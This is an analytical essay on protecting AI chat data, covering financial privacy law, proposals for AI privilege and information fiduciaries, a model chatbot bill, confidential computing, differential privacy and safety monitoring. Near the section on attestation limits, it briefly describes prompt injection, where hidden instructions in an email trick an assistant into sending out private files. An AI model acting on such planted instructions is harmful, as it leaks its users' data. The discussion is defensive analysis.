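ChatGPT's finance feature became available to US Plus and Pro subscribers in June 2026. According to OpenAI's *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026), users can connect accounts from more than 12,000 institutions through Plaid, a company that links bank accounts to apps. ChatGPT can then see balances, transactions, investments and debts, but not full account numbers. The user's normal training setting applies to conversations about the connected accounts. OpenAI deletes synced data within 30 days after a user disconnects an account, but not the financial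 details in past conversations.

The announcement doesn't mention a financial privacy law. The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act may still apply, because it covers companies significantly engaged in financial activities, which can include giving financial advice. OpenAI could reply that it runs a general assistant and tells users the feature doesn't replace professional advice. It is also unclear whether the act's limits on reuse apply when a customer sends her own bank data to an assistant.

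In October 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a rule that would limit what companies do with bank data they receive at a customer's request to what is reasonably necessary for the service the customer asked for. Targeted advertising and selling the data would not count as part of that service. Banks challenged the rule in court, and in 2025 the bureau began to reconsider it.

### Testing the argument by analogy

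OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has argued that the differences between these listeners are hard to justify. Altman (2025), in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, wrote that conversations with AI need the same level of protection as conversations with a doctor or lawyer. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People tell assistants the same kinds of things they tell doctors, lawyers and banks.
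2. They rely on assistants for similar help.
3. Reuse or disclosure can harm them in similar ways.
4. Providers should therefore owe them similar duties.

There is strong evidence that people tell AI assistants the kinds of things they tell doctors and banks. OpenAI reports that more than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and more than 200 million a month about money. Surveys and chat logs show that many of these conversations include personal details. But the conversations also mix topics. A user might ask about insulin, a birthday present and a television series in one sitting, whereas almost everything a patient tells a doctor relates to their care.

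Reliance is partly similar. An assistant gives Joan tailored advice, and it needs to know her circumstances to do that well. But it has no licence, and nobody can strike it off for bad advice. The law professor Ira Robbins makes this his main objection in *Against an AI Privilege*. He argues that the law protects relationships rather than functions, so software that does some of a therapist's work doesn't acquire a therapist's legal status. He points out that nobody proposes a privilege for calculators just because they compute as accountants do.

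The objection is persuasive against giving assistants the legal status of professionals, but much weaker against limiting what companies do with data. HIPAA binds claims clearinghouses because they handle patients' records, even though they don't treat patients or exercise medical judgement. Credit bureaus also have legal duties to people they may never have spoken to. Both have these duties because they hold sensitive information that others could use against someone, and AI providers hold such information too.

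The premise about harm doesn't depend on licences. A life insurer could use Joan's diagnosis in the same way whether it came from a doctor's file or a chat. Chats can reveal more than a medical record because they combine health with debts and family life. They can also be less accurate, which makes some harms more likely. An insurer could act on a false inference that a doctor would have corrected.

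Professional duties also have exceptions that are hard to apply to AI assistants. In many states a therapist must act when a patient poses a serious danger to someone else. Robbins argues that AI can't exercise clinical judgement or intervene in this way. Providers can sometimes intervene, though. Altman wrote that OpenAI would try to contact the parents of a user under 18 who has suicidal thoughts, and the authorities if harm was imminent. But staff who read a chat know only what someone typed, and may mistake fiction for a real plan.

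Strict confidentiality could make it impossible for companies to intervene when users reveal plans for violence. Newman (2026), in *'AI privilege' debate looms large as chatbots are entrusted with users' secrets*, reports that a school shooting in Canada and a weapons raid in France intensified the debate about what companies should do in such cases. Altman's proposal would keep automated monitoring for serious misuse and allow human review of the most serious cases.

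Health law may offer a way to reconcile safety review with confidentiality. HIPAA allows a doctor to disclose patient information to prevent a serious and imminent threat, but this does not allow the doctor to sell it. A chatbot law could likewise permit safety review but bar reviewers from using the conversations for anything else, much as the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act restricts how recipients use some shared financial data. Reviewers would still see some private conversations that turned out to be harmless, and some users in distress might say less as a result.

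The analogy therefore supports a duty to limit secondary use more strongly than it supports a duty to behave like a doctor. It also supports a similar duty for information about mortgage arrears, even though most privacy laws protect debt less than illness.

### AI privilege

Business Insider reports that Altman raised the idea of "AI privilege", an equivalent of attorney-client privilege for AI chats, in an interview with The Atlantic. He returned to it in 2025 during the dispute over The New York Times' demand for chat logs. VentureBeat's *Sam Altman calls for AI privilege as OpenAI clarifies court order* quotes his posts from that time.

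Robbins identifies four elements that established privileges share: a relationship of trust between people, an enforceable duty of secrecy on the listener, a conversation held for the protected purpose, and a public benefit that outweighs the lost evidence. He finds all four missing from conversations with AI assistants. He sees no evidence that people need a privilege before they will confide in assistants. The surveys partly support him, since many people confide despite their doubts, though some hold back.

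A privilege could also attract abuse. Robbins warns that people could run damaging material through an assistant and then claim that the court can't see it. Judges would have to decide which parts of a conversation were privileged. *AI Privilege*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, adds that lawmakers would need rules for stored memories and for records of what AI agents have done.

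The same article objects that it is hard to justify hiding chats from courts while the provider can use them for training and advertising, which applies directly to OpenAI. A credible privilege might require that the provider be legally forbidden or technically unable to read the protected conversations. Five months after Altman's post, OpenAI began selling ads that draw on chats, which weakens the case for treating its users' conversations like talks with a doctor.

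*AI Privilege and the Legal Services Crisis*, an essay in the Stanford Law Review, describes legal commentary as split. Judges have already protected some litigants who used AI to prepare their own cases. The strongest argument for a narrow privilege is that people who can't afford a lawyer or therapist would otherwise have less protection than people who can. Robbins accepts that this is a problem but would address it with limits on retention and secondary use, short default storage periods, opt-in consent for training on sensitive conversations, and mandatory independent audits.

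His remedy fits the risks to Joan better than a privilege would. A privilege would help if an insurer wanted her chats as evidence in a lawsuit, but not if her provider sold them to that insurer or a thief stole them.

### Information fiduciaries

A fiduciary has a legal duty to act in another person's interests, as a lawyer does for a client. In *Information Fiduciaries in the Digital Age* (2014), the law professor Jack Balkin proposed extending a version of this duty to companies that collect people's data. He argued that a company can owe such a duty even if it never promised one in a contract. He also thought the idea could protect privacy without violating the free-speech guarantee in the US Constitution, because the law already restricts what doctors and lawyers may reveal about their clients.

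Balkin's *The Fiduciary Model of Privacy* (2020) proposes duties of confidentiality, care and loyalty that follow data to whoever receives it. These duties would still protect a patient's medical record after she sends it from a clinic to an app, where current protection can lapse. They would also have bound the brokers that bought driving data from General Motors.

Khan and Pozen, in *Symposium*, summarise the best-known critique. Lina Khan, who later chaired the FTC, and David Pozen wrote about Facebook, and their objections apply unevenly to assistants:

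- Directors already owe duties to shareholders, whose interests often conflict with users' interests. This applies to ad-funded assistants. It applies less to subscriptions, where the user is also the paying customer.
- Facebook provides a network, not expert advice, and doesn't need most of the data it collects. An assistant does give individual advice, and often needs sensitive facts to do so. On this point an assistant resembles a doctor more than Facebook does.
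- Clients of a lawyer understand the basic terms of the relationship, but most Facebook users didn't know that the company classified their interests. The same problem exists for assistants, as Grosse and Ebert's survey showed.

Khan and Pozen also argue that the real problem is Facebook's advertising business and market power, and that fiduciary duties could distract lawmakers from both. Balkin's proposal doesn't ban advertising based on people's behaviour. A loyal provider might still be allowed to show Joan an ad for an expensive loan, and a court would have to decide whether the ad served her interests.

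*A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2020) defends the information fiduciary model against the objection that it conflicts with corporate law. Directors have to pursue profit within the law, so a statutory duty to users would limit what they could do for shareholders, as safety rules already do. A hospital company with shareholders, for example, still has to obey HIPAA. The vagueness of a duty of loyalty is a harder problem, and a specific ban on selling chats or using them in underwriting would be easier for courts to apply.

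### The People-First Chatbot Bill

In January 2026 three US advocacy groups published a model law that state legislatures could adopt. More than 70 organisations supported it, according to EPIC's *Broad, Diverse Coalition Backs New People-First Model Chatbot Bill* (2026). The June version, Winters, Williams and Bouffard (2026), in *People-First Chatbot Bill*, covers every chatbot and would change the rules for Joan's conversations in several ways:

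| Practice | Rule in the June 2026 version |
|---|---|
| Advertising | No use of chat logs to choose, target or adapt ads |
| Sale | No sale of chat logs |
| Training | Only with an adult's separate consent; never on minors' chats |
| Storage | Five years at most, with exceptions for legal duties |
| Emotional profiling | Only as far as a user's express request requires |
| Government access | Only with a wiretap warrant |
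| Enforcement | Public officials and users can sue; at least $5,000 per violation of the privacy rules |

Consent would have to be given in response to a specific request, so accepting general terms would not count. Refusing could take no more steps than agreeing, and a provider couldn't charge more or offer a worse service to people who refused to let their chats be used for training. A provider that unlawfully used the chats of one million people for advertising could face damages claims of $5 billion if each person counted as one violation and sued.

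The bill sensibly excludes processing for user safety from its definition of emotional profiling. Its five-year limit is less impressive, because although it would restrict ChatGPT and Claude, which set no time limit on ordinary chats, it is more than three times as long as Gemini's default.

The bill's ban on sales covers chat logs, which the bill defines as inputs, outputs and records of them, but doesn't clearly cover a score inferred from a log. The bill includes inferences in its separate definition of personal data, but bans only the sale of logs. A provider could therefore keep Joan's conversations and sell the label "behind on mortgage." The restriction on emotional profiling might cover a label such as "anxious," but it is unclear whether a debt counts as a "vulnerability" under that rule. An earlier version quoted by Zweifel-Keegan restricted the classification of users' "personality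 or behavioral characteristics," which might have covered more.

The drafters could close the loophole by extending the ban to inferences, as Washington's health law does, and by prohibiting the use of chat-derived data in underwriting. The bill doesn't mention insurers or lenders. It also covers only companies that provide chatbots, so it wouldn't stop a browser extension from copying conversations. The credit-reporting law might apply to the buyer in either case if someone used the information to decide eligibility.

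The bill also bars providers from representing that a user's chat log is confidential. This would stop companies from misleading people about ordinary chats, but it could also stop a company from telling users that it had built a system whose chats it couldn't read. That could discourage companies from building such systems.

Few other chatbot bills focus on privacy. Zweifel-Keegan found that dozens of state bills dealt with safety, while privacy provisions were less common. The U.S. Senate's *Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026), introduced in March, is aimed at young people, so an adult such as Joan would probably gain little from it. Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* reports that state bills define "chatbot" in widely different ways, so a tool covered in one state may fall outside the law in another.

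## Safeguards that labs could adopt

AI companies can protect chat records without waiting for new laws. A safeguard breaks at least one of the five links between what a user confides and the harm it can cause. Breaking an early link usually protects people best, because a fact that nobody recorded can't reach a data broker, a thief or an insurer.

### Recording and keeping less

If an AI model runs on Joan's own phone, no provider receives her words. Apple's assistant handles requests this way when it can, according to Axios. Quality is lower, because a phone can run only a fairly small model. Scientific American's *Apple’s new Siri can run your digital life. The catch is privacy* reports that requests too complex for the phone go to Apple's servers. On-device processing also doesn't help if someone gets into the phone, or if Joan passes her question on to an outside service such as ChatGPT.

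Most assistants run on servers, where a default storage limit like Gemini's protects people who never open the settings. At the illustrative leak rate of 1% a year used earlier, a chat stored for 18 months has about a 1.5% chance of exposure, compared with about 0.25% for one stored for 90 days. A storage limit also deletes conversations that people expected to find again.

A provider can protect old conversations by encrypting them with a key that only the user's devices hold. The Swiss company Proton stores chat history this way for its assistant, Lumo. A thief who copied the servers would get unreadable text. But if the user loses the key, the provider can't restore the history. The text is also exposed again whenever the user continues an old conversation on an ordinary server.

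Providers could also stop making how they store chats depend on whether users allow training. Christakis recommends that users be able to keep their full history with training switched off, and that the storage period be the same whether or not they allow training. Google and Anthropic would both have to change their current settings. Christakis also recommends that an opt-out still apply when a user clicks thumbs up or thumbs down. The provider could record only the rating and ask before attaching the conversation, though it would then receive fewer examples of bad answers.

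### Confidential computing

Companies have long encrypted data stored on disks or sent over networks. But a server normally decrypts a prompt before a model processes it, as Kerner explains in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (2026), and the company that runs the server can then read it. In confidential computing, the server's processor closes this gap by encrypting the memory of a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, and keeping the key inside the chip. The server's operating system and administrators can access only encrypted data.

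Joan can't inspect a server in a distant data centre, so her phone needs proof that the sealed area exists and runs the right program. The process that supplies this proof is called attestation. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), which the company updated in October 2026, describes the version behind Incognito Chat. If Joan used it for her message about diabetes and her mortgage, the process would be:

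1. Before it uses a program, Meta computes the program's fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program. Meta sends the fingerprint to a log run by another company, Cloudflare, which signs and dates the entry.
2. When the server starts, a security processor in its AMD chip computes the fingerprint of the software that is loading. Each layer of software then checks the next one before running it.
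3. Joan's phone contacts the server through a relay run by a third company, Fastly, and sends a random number that it has not used before.
4. The sealed area creates a new pair of encryption keys. The chip signs a report that ties together the software's fingerprint, the new public key and Joan's random number.
5. The phone checks the signature against AMD's root key, which the app already contains. It also checks that the random number matches, that Cloudflare has logged the software and that Meta has not revoked it.
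6. If any check fails, the phone sends nothing. Otherwise it encrypts Joan's message so that only the sealed area can read it.

The server deletes the text after answering. Because it remembers nothing, the phone sends the earlier messages again with each new question.

A relay run by Fastly makes it harder to link a message to a person. Fastly sees the user's internet address but can't read the message, while Meta handles the encrypted message without seeing the address. The security company NCC Group pointed out in a 2025 assessment that this protection depends on Meta and Fastly not colluding (cited in Christakis and Swire, 2026, *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats*).

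Several companies now offer confidential computing. Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 and extended it to Google's data centres in 2026. For critical components there, Apple requires proof from the hardware of at least two independent vendors (*Expanding Private Cloud Compute*). The browser company Brave offers confidential computing for chats with one open model in its assistant (*Brave Browser AI Leo Gets End-to-end Encrypted Chat*). The Canadian company Cohere sells it to businesses. OpenAI said in November 2026 that it was testing the technology (Miller, *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, 2026). Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* sets out design principles for protecting both customers' data and the model.

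### What attestation can miss

Attestation proves which program is running, but someone still has to check that the program is harmless. Apple publishes all its server programs for anyone to inspect. Meta releases its programs to eligible researchers but keeps its models and system prompts (standing instructions for the models) private. Cohere plans to publish its server software so that auditors can confirm it doesn't log or export data.

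The fingerprint must also cover everything that can affect the program. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes the security company Trail of Bits' review of Meta's system before launch, which found 28 problems, eight of them serious. One problem was that the server loaded configuration files after computing the fingerprint. An insider at Meta could have used such a file to load code that copied every message, and Joan's phone would still have accepted the attestation.

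The original design also had no random number from the phone, so an attacker who broke into one sealed area once could have saved its report and keys and used them on a fake server indefinitely. Before launch, Meta completely fixed 16 of the 28 problems and partially fixed four. It chose not to fix the other eight, which were minor, and explained why. The audit is reassuring about those particular flaws, but it also shows that a system can pass its own attestation checks while exposing messages.

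The hardware used for confidential computing also has limits. AMD excludes some attacks that work by observing a chip's activity from the threats its technology is meant to stop. On Meta's current Nvidia hardware, the links between graphics chips are unencrypted. Confidential computing therefore protects much better against a curious employee, or a subpoena for stored chats, than against a skilled attacker with physical access to the server.

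It also can't protect data that the assistant sends out. The cryptographer Matthew Green makes this point in Cryptography Engineering's *Apple's Siri AI, or more shouting into the void about private agents* (2026). He accepts that Apple's design probably keeps Apple and Google from reading what a phone sends for processing. But an assistant that books a dinner has to search for restaurants, and the easiest way is to give a search engine all its information about the guests. If Joan asked such an assistant to find a dietitian, its search might mention both her diabetes and her arrears. Meta says it doesn't link Incognito Chat's web searches to a user's identity and that users can switch them off, but the wording of a search can still identify someone.

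Green also warns that a message from a stranger, such as an email, could contain hidden instructions that trick an assistant into sending out private files. Sealed hardware would not prevent this, because it would run the tricked assistant like any other. AI features in messaging apps are also in tension with people's expectation that only the participants will see a conversation. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) conclude in *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs* that trusted hardware has not resolved this tension.

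### Stopping chats from moving

Chats that a provider can read need other protections. Some cheap measures would keep these chats from reaching new recipients or being used for new purposes.

| Safeguard | Who does something like it now | Cost | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trackers on chat pages | Duck.ai contacted no outside company in Jazlan and colleagues' test | Less information about faults and about which ads bring in customers | The provider can forward data from its own servers |
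| Neutral page titles | Any site that doesn't build titles from prompts | Browser tabs are harder to tell apart | Trackers that read the whole page |
| Separate memory for health and money | Proposed by Christakis for health | Less personal answers elsewhere | Facts that the software files wrongly |
| No ads based on sensitive chats | Meta, for health, politics and religion | Lost revenue | Subjects missing from the list, such as debt |
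| Tight limits on what apps receive | OpenAI's rules for app developers | More questions for the user to answer | Facts the assistant adds by itself |

Jazlan and colleagues describe how a provider can keep its analytics tools and still leak less information. It can title every page "Chat" and show the real title only in its own sidebar. It can replace the conversation's URL with a generic one before a tracker reports it. It should keep session-replay tools off pages where people are logged in, or at least mask the prompts, answers and account details.

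Separating an assistant's memory by subject would stop it from using what it knows about Joan's debts when she asks for ideas for her sister's birthday present. The software would file each fact under a subject, such as health or money, and retrieve sensitive facts only in conversations about their subject. Some facts are relevant to more than one subject. If Joan wanted a cheap meal plan because of her arrears, the assistant would have to ask whether it may use what it knows about her finances. Asking takes a few seconds and also shows her what the assistant remembers.

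To exclude sensitive chats from advertising, a provider has to identify them. Keeping Joan's diabetes out of ad targeting requires the provider's software to detect that she is talking about diabetes, which creates the label that King worried might reach an insurer. The provider can delete the label as soon as it has chosen the ads. OpenAI's European rule, under which ads don't draw on past chats, would at least remove the reason to store it.

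Limits on apps work best if the user can see what the assistant is about to send. For example, the assistant could show Joan a short form with her address and the age of her roof filled in before sending anything to an insurer's app. If the assistant had added "two missed mortgage payments", she could delete it.

### Training on fewer and safer chats

With opt-in training, a provider trains only on the chats of people who have agreed to it, as Google already does for teenagers. Few people change a default, so the provider would have far fewer chats to train on, and these might be unrepresentative. Providers could pay people who opt in, which would make the exchange explicit.

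Providers can also filter chats before training. Software that removes names, phone numbers and loan numbers takes out the details most useful to a fraudster and easiest to find automatically. It does much less to hide who wrote the text, as Wen and Li's test of masked interviews showed. Removing duplicates also helps. Kandpal and colleagues found that limiting how much of the training data came from any one person made that person harder to detect, but left the developer with less data.

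### Differential privacy

Filters reduce risk by an unknown amount, while differential privacy sets a mathematical limit on how much one record can change what a trained model reveals.

During training, the software caps how much each text can adjust the model and adds random noise to the total. A model trained with Joan's letter then looks almost the same as one trained without it. The formal condition compares any two datasets that differ in one record, and any set S of possible trained models:

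P(model in S, with the record) ≤ e^ε × P(model in S, without the record) + δ

A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger protection. The term δ (delta) allows a tiny chance that the protection fails. Now let S be all the models that would lead an attacker to answer "member". The left side becomes the attack's true-positive rate (TPR), and the probability on the right becomes its false-positive rate (FPR):

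TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ

The limit holds for every possible membership inference attack, including those not yet invented. In the earlier example, with 100 members among 10,000 candidate texts, the attack made 5 correct hits and about 10 false ones at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. With ε = 1 and a negligible δ, an attacker can identify at most 0.27% of the members at the same false-positive rate, which is 0.27 expected correct hits instead of 5.

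| ε | Most members an attack can catch at a 0.1% false-positive rate | Expected correct hits | False hits | Highest chance that a hit is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27% | 0.27 | 10 | 2.7% |
| 2 | 0.74% | 0.74 | 10 | 7% |
| 4 | 5.5% | 5.5 | 10 | 36% |
| 8 | 100% | 100 | 10 | 91% |

At ε = 4, the guarantee allows an attack slightly better than the one in the unprotected example. At ε = 8, it rules out nothing at this false-positive rate. Training with a large ε may still help in practice, because real attacks are usually much weaker than the guarantee allows, but it guarantees almost nothing. A provider that advertises differential privacy without giving its ε therefore tells users very little about how well their data is protected.

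The guarantee also depends on what counts as one record. Google's VaultGemma, a 1-billion-parameter language model released in September 2025, has an ε of at most 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. That would cover Joan's letter if it appeared once. If she contributed ten chats, each with an ε of 1, their combined limit would be an ε of 10. Since e^10 is about 22,000, that would give her no useful protection.

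To protect a person, the developer has to cap the combined effect of everything that person wrote, then add enough noise to hide it. Google has used per-device protection to train the small models that suggest the next word on its phone keyboard. Protecting each person lowers a model's quality more than protecting each record, unless a very large number of people contribute.

Google compared VaultGemma with older models on standard tests and concluded that private training gave results similar to those of ordinary models from about five years earlier. But it found no detectable memorisation when it gave VaultGemma the first 50 tokens of training texts and checked whether the model continued them. The loss of quality is much smaller when a developer uses differential privacy only for fine-tuning. Da Yu and colleagues found in 2021 that an older language model scored 87.8% on a language-understanding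 test after private fine-tuning with an ε of 6.7, compared with 90.2% without privacy. However, an ε of 6.7 gives a weak privacy guarantee.

A provider could train a model on public text in the ordinary way and use differential privacy only when it trains on customers' chats. That would protect the chats at the stage where Mireshghallah and Li consider memorisation a real risk. It would not protect the stored chats themselves. It also would not stop the finished model from inferring that someone who asks for low-sugar recipes has diabetes, since the model could learn that connection from thousands of other people.

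### A ban on use for insurance, credit and jobs

A provider could promise in its terms never to use chats to help anyone decide whether a person gets insurance, credit or a job, or at what price. A vague promise would be easy to avoid, so the ban would need four features:

- It covers anything inferred from chats as well as the text itself.
- It binds the provider itself, including its own hiring.
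- Every partner that receives data must accept the same ban and pass it on to its own partners.
- Users can enforce it in court as a term of their contract.

Facebook's rules provide a precedent. In November 2016, the British insurer Admiral was about to offer young drivers discounts based on an analysis of their Facebook posts. The drivers would have consented, but Facebook blocked the plan because its rules barred companies from using its data to decide eligibility. A company that controls access to data can therefore enforce such a ban even against a large insurer.

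Providers would lose little from the ban, since none is known to sell chats for these purposes. Insurers and lenders could object that extra information helps some people, such as careful drivers or borrowers with no credit history. An exception could let users send specific facts after seeing them, which would also allow insurers to keep offering quotes in ChatGPT. But under this exception, an insurer might offer a large discount to anyone who exports their chats, and people who refused would in effect pay more for privacy. Providers can't prevent this by themselves, because users can copy their own conversations, so legislators would have to ban insurers from offering such discounts.

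A merger or bankruptcy can lead a company to break its promise not to share user data. In 2000 the bankrupt toy retailer Toysmart tried to sell its customer list after promising never to share it. The Federal Trade Commission sued, and a Disney subsidiary eventually paid $50,000 to have the list destroyed. US bankruptcy law now generally lets a company sell personal information against its own privacy policy only after an independent ombudsman is appointed and a judge approves the sale.

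A provider that bans secondary use of chats can help the ban survive a sale of the company. It can write into its terms that a buyer must accept the ban, and that it will delete the chats of anyone who doesn't agree to the transfer. Creditors may object, because the company could then sell for less. Deletion and encryption protect users more reliably than any promise, since a buyer can't misuse chats that it doesn't receive or can't read.

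### Audits and notice

Users can't see whether a provider keeps its promises, so someone independent has to check. Auditors could read the provider's contracts with partners, trace samples of outgoing data, and compare the records of which employees opened chats against the reasons they gave. Christakis recommends access records that nobody can alter and regular outside reviews of them.

Outsiders can also test a service without the company's help. Miller describes how the security researcher HD Moore planted fake secrets in prompts sent to AI companies and watched for anyone who used them. OpenRouter, which passes prompts to many companies' models, then disconnected three of those companies. One was apparently Phala, which runs only services based on sealed hardware. The use of a planted secret shows that someone misused a prompt, but not where along its route they obtained it.

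A provider could tell users about a subpoena before complying, so that they have time to ask a judge to block or narrow it. This matters most for people who have no part in the lawsuit, such as the ChatGPT users whose logs went to The New York Times' lawyers. Notifying users mostly adds administrative work. But a court can forbid notice in a criminal investigation, where a warning might lead a suspect to destroy evidence.

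### Sealed Mode

Christakis combines many of these measures in a proposal called Sealed Mode, a clearly labelled part of an assistant for very sensitive subjects. His main example is a section for health and wellbeing, with these defaults:

- The provider doesn't train on the conversations, apart from narrow safety exceptions.
- Any health profile stays inside the section, and the user can see and delete it.
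- The section has no ads, and nothing in it influences ads elsewhere.
- The provider deletes conversations quickly.
- Staff read a conversation only in exceptional cases that meet set criteria.
- Strict access controls, permanent access records and independent reviews limit what insiders can do.

Christakis also recommends encryption and, where feasible, confidential computing. Unlike a temporary chat, Sealed Mode can carry information into later conversations. Joan's sealed section could store the fact that she has diabetes, along with her medicines and allergies, for the assistant to use whenever she asks a health question.

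Incognito Chat comes closest to this design, according to Christakis and Swire. It goes further by remembering nothing between conversations, which protects people better but makes the assistant less useful to someone who manages an illness for years. In *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI*, Christakis cites a 2024 Consumer Reports survey in which 45% of US adults thought chatbot companies should never store health information. Many of them might prefer Incognito Chat's design to a stored health profile, however well protected.

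Sealing one subject at a time would work poorly for Joan, whose message combines diabetes with missed mortgage payments. Christakis wants the health section to refuse or redirect unrelated requests, so that people can't use it to hide abuse. Joan could get her meal plan there, but she would have to go to the ordinary chat for the letter, and her debts would have less protection there. A separate section for money would help, but she would have to split one problem into two conversations. A mode that covered every subject would suit her better but would be harder to police.

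Someone also has to verify that the mode works as advertised. Christakis considers promises by the company, a technical standard with certification, and approval by a regulator. Promises are quickest but hard to check, while regulators may not keep up with changes to the product. Attestation can help because it lets outsiders confirm which program a provider is running without relying on the provider's word.

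### Safety monitoring and private chats

Some people use assistants to plan violence or fraud, and others describe wanting to kill themselves. A provider that can't read these chats can't alert anyone. After a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026, plaintiffs sued OpenAI, which had not referred the case to the police. Christakis and Swire expect law enforcement agencies to cite such cases when they argue against making chats unreadable to providers.

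Letting staff read flagged conversations also exposes many people who are no danger to anyone. Suppose that one conversation in 100,000 reveals a serious and imminent threat, and that a filter catches 90% of these but wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. Among a billion conversations, the filter would find 9,000 of the 10,000 real threats and flag about a million harmless conversations. Reviewers would read roughly 110 private conversations for every real threat found. Some people would accept that loss of privacy to find 9,000 people in danger. But if people learned that staff might read what they wrote, some of those at risk would stop confiding in the assistant, and the filter could no longer find them.

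Some safety measures can still work inside sealed hardware. Christakis and Swire explain that the model in Incognito Chat can refuse a dangerous request, and that separate filters inside the sealed area can block one the model would have answered. The system can direct a suicidal person to expert help and temporarily block someone who repeatedly tries to get around the rules. Meta sees none of this unless the user reports the conversation.

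These measures stop the assistant from helping, but they can't warn a victim or send an ambulance. They also miss some dangers, such as a plan disguised as fiction or spread over many messages. Ordinary monitoring misses some of these too, but a provider that can read chats may learn from its mistakes. Because the sealed area keeps no record of past chats, it can't link a threat on Monday with a question about weapons on Thursday.

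Investigators would still have other evidence, such as the location records, device information and ordinary cloud backups that Christakis and Swire point to. But this evidence helps mainly after the police suspect someone. A provider's filter might identify a person nobody had noticed, so the loss would be greatest for prevention.

Providers also have a legal reason to seal chats, separate from users' privacy. Much of the litigation against chatbot companies depends on what they knew, so a company that monitors carefully creates evidence that plaintiffs can use against it, while a company that can't read chats avoids much of that risk. Christakis and Swire conclude that accountability would have to move to the design stage, when the company sets the rules for its filters and refusals. Regulators could require providers to test the filters and refusals before launch with invented conversations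 about suicide, violence and fraud, and to publish how many the system missed.

As a compromise, software in the sealed area could release a conversation to human reviewers only if the conversation met strict published criteria. Attestation could prove to users that the server was running exactly that rule. Green's objection to AI agents applies here too. He argues that once an assistant can report people, the difference between a helpful agent and a government spy is mostly in its instructions, which a government could order the provider to change. Meta's log would show outsiders that its system prompts had changed, but not the new wording, because Meta keeps the prompts private. A release rule would be acceptable only if the provider published its exact wording and warned users before any change.

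Without such a rule, the fairest arrangement is to let adults choose between ordinary and sealed chats. In ordinary chats, trained staff could review flagged messages, and the provider would use what they read only for safety. In sealed chats, the software would refuse dangerous requests and offer help, and nobody would read the text. Some people planning harm would choose sealed chats, but they can already run a model on their own computer, where no provider can monitor them. Children may not understand that nobody can step in, so a provider has good reason to limit sealed chats to adults.
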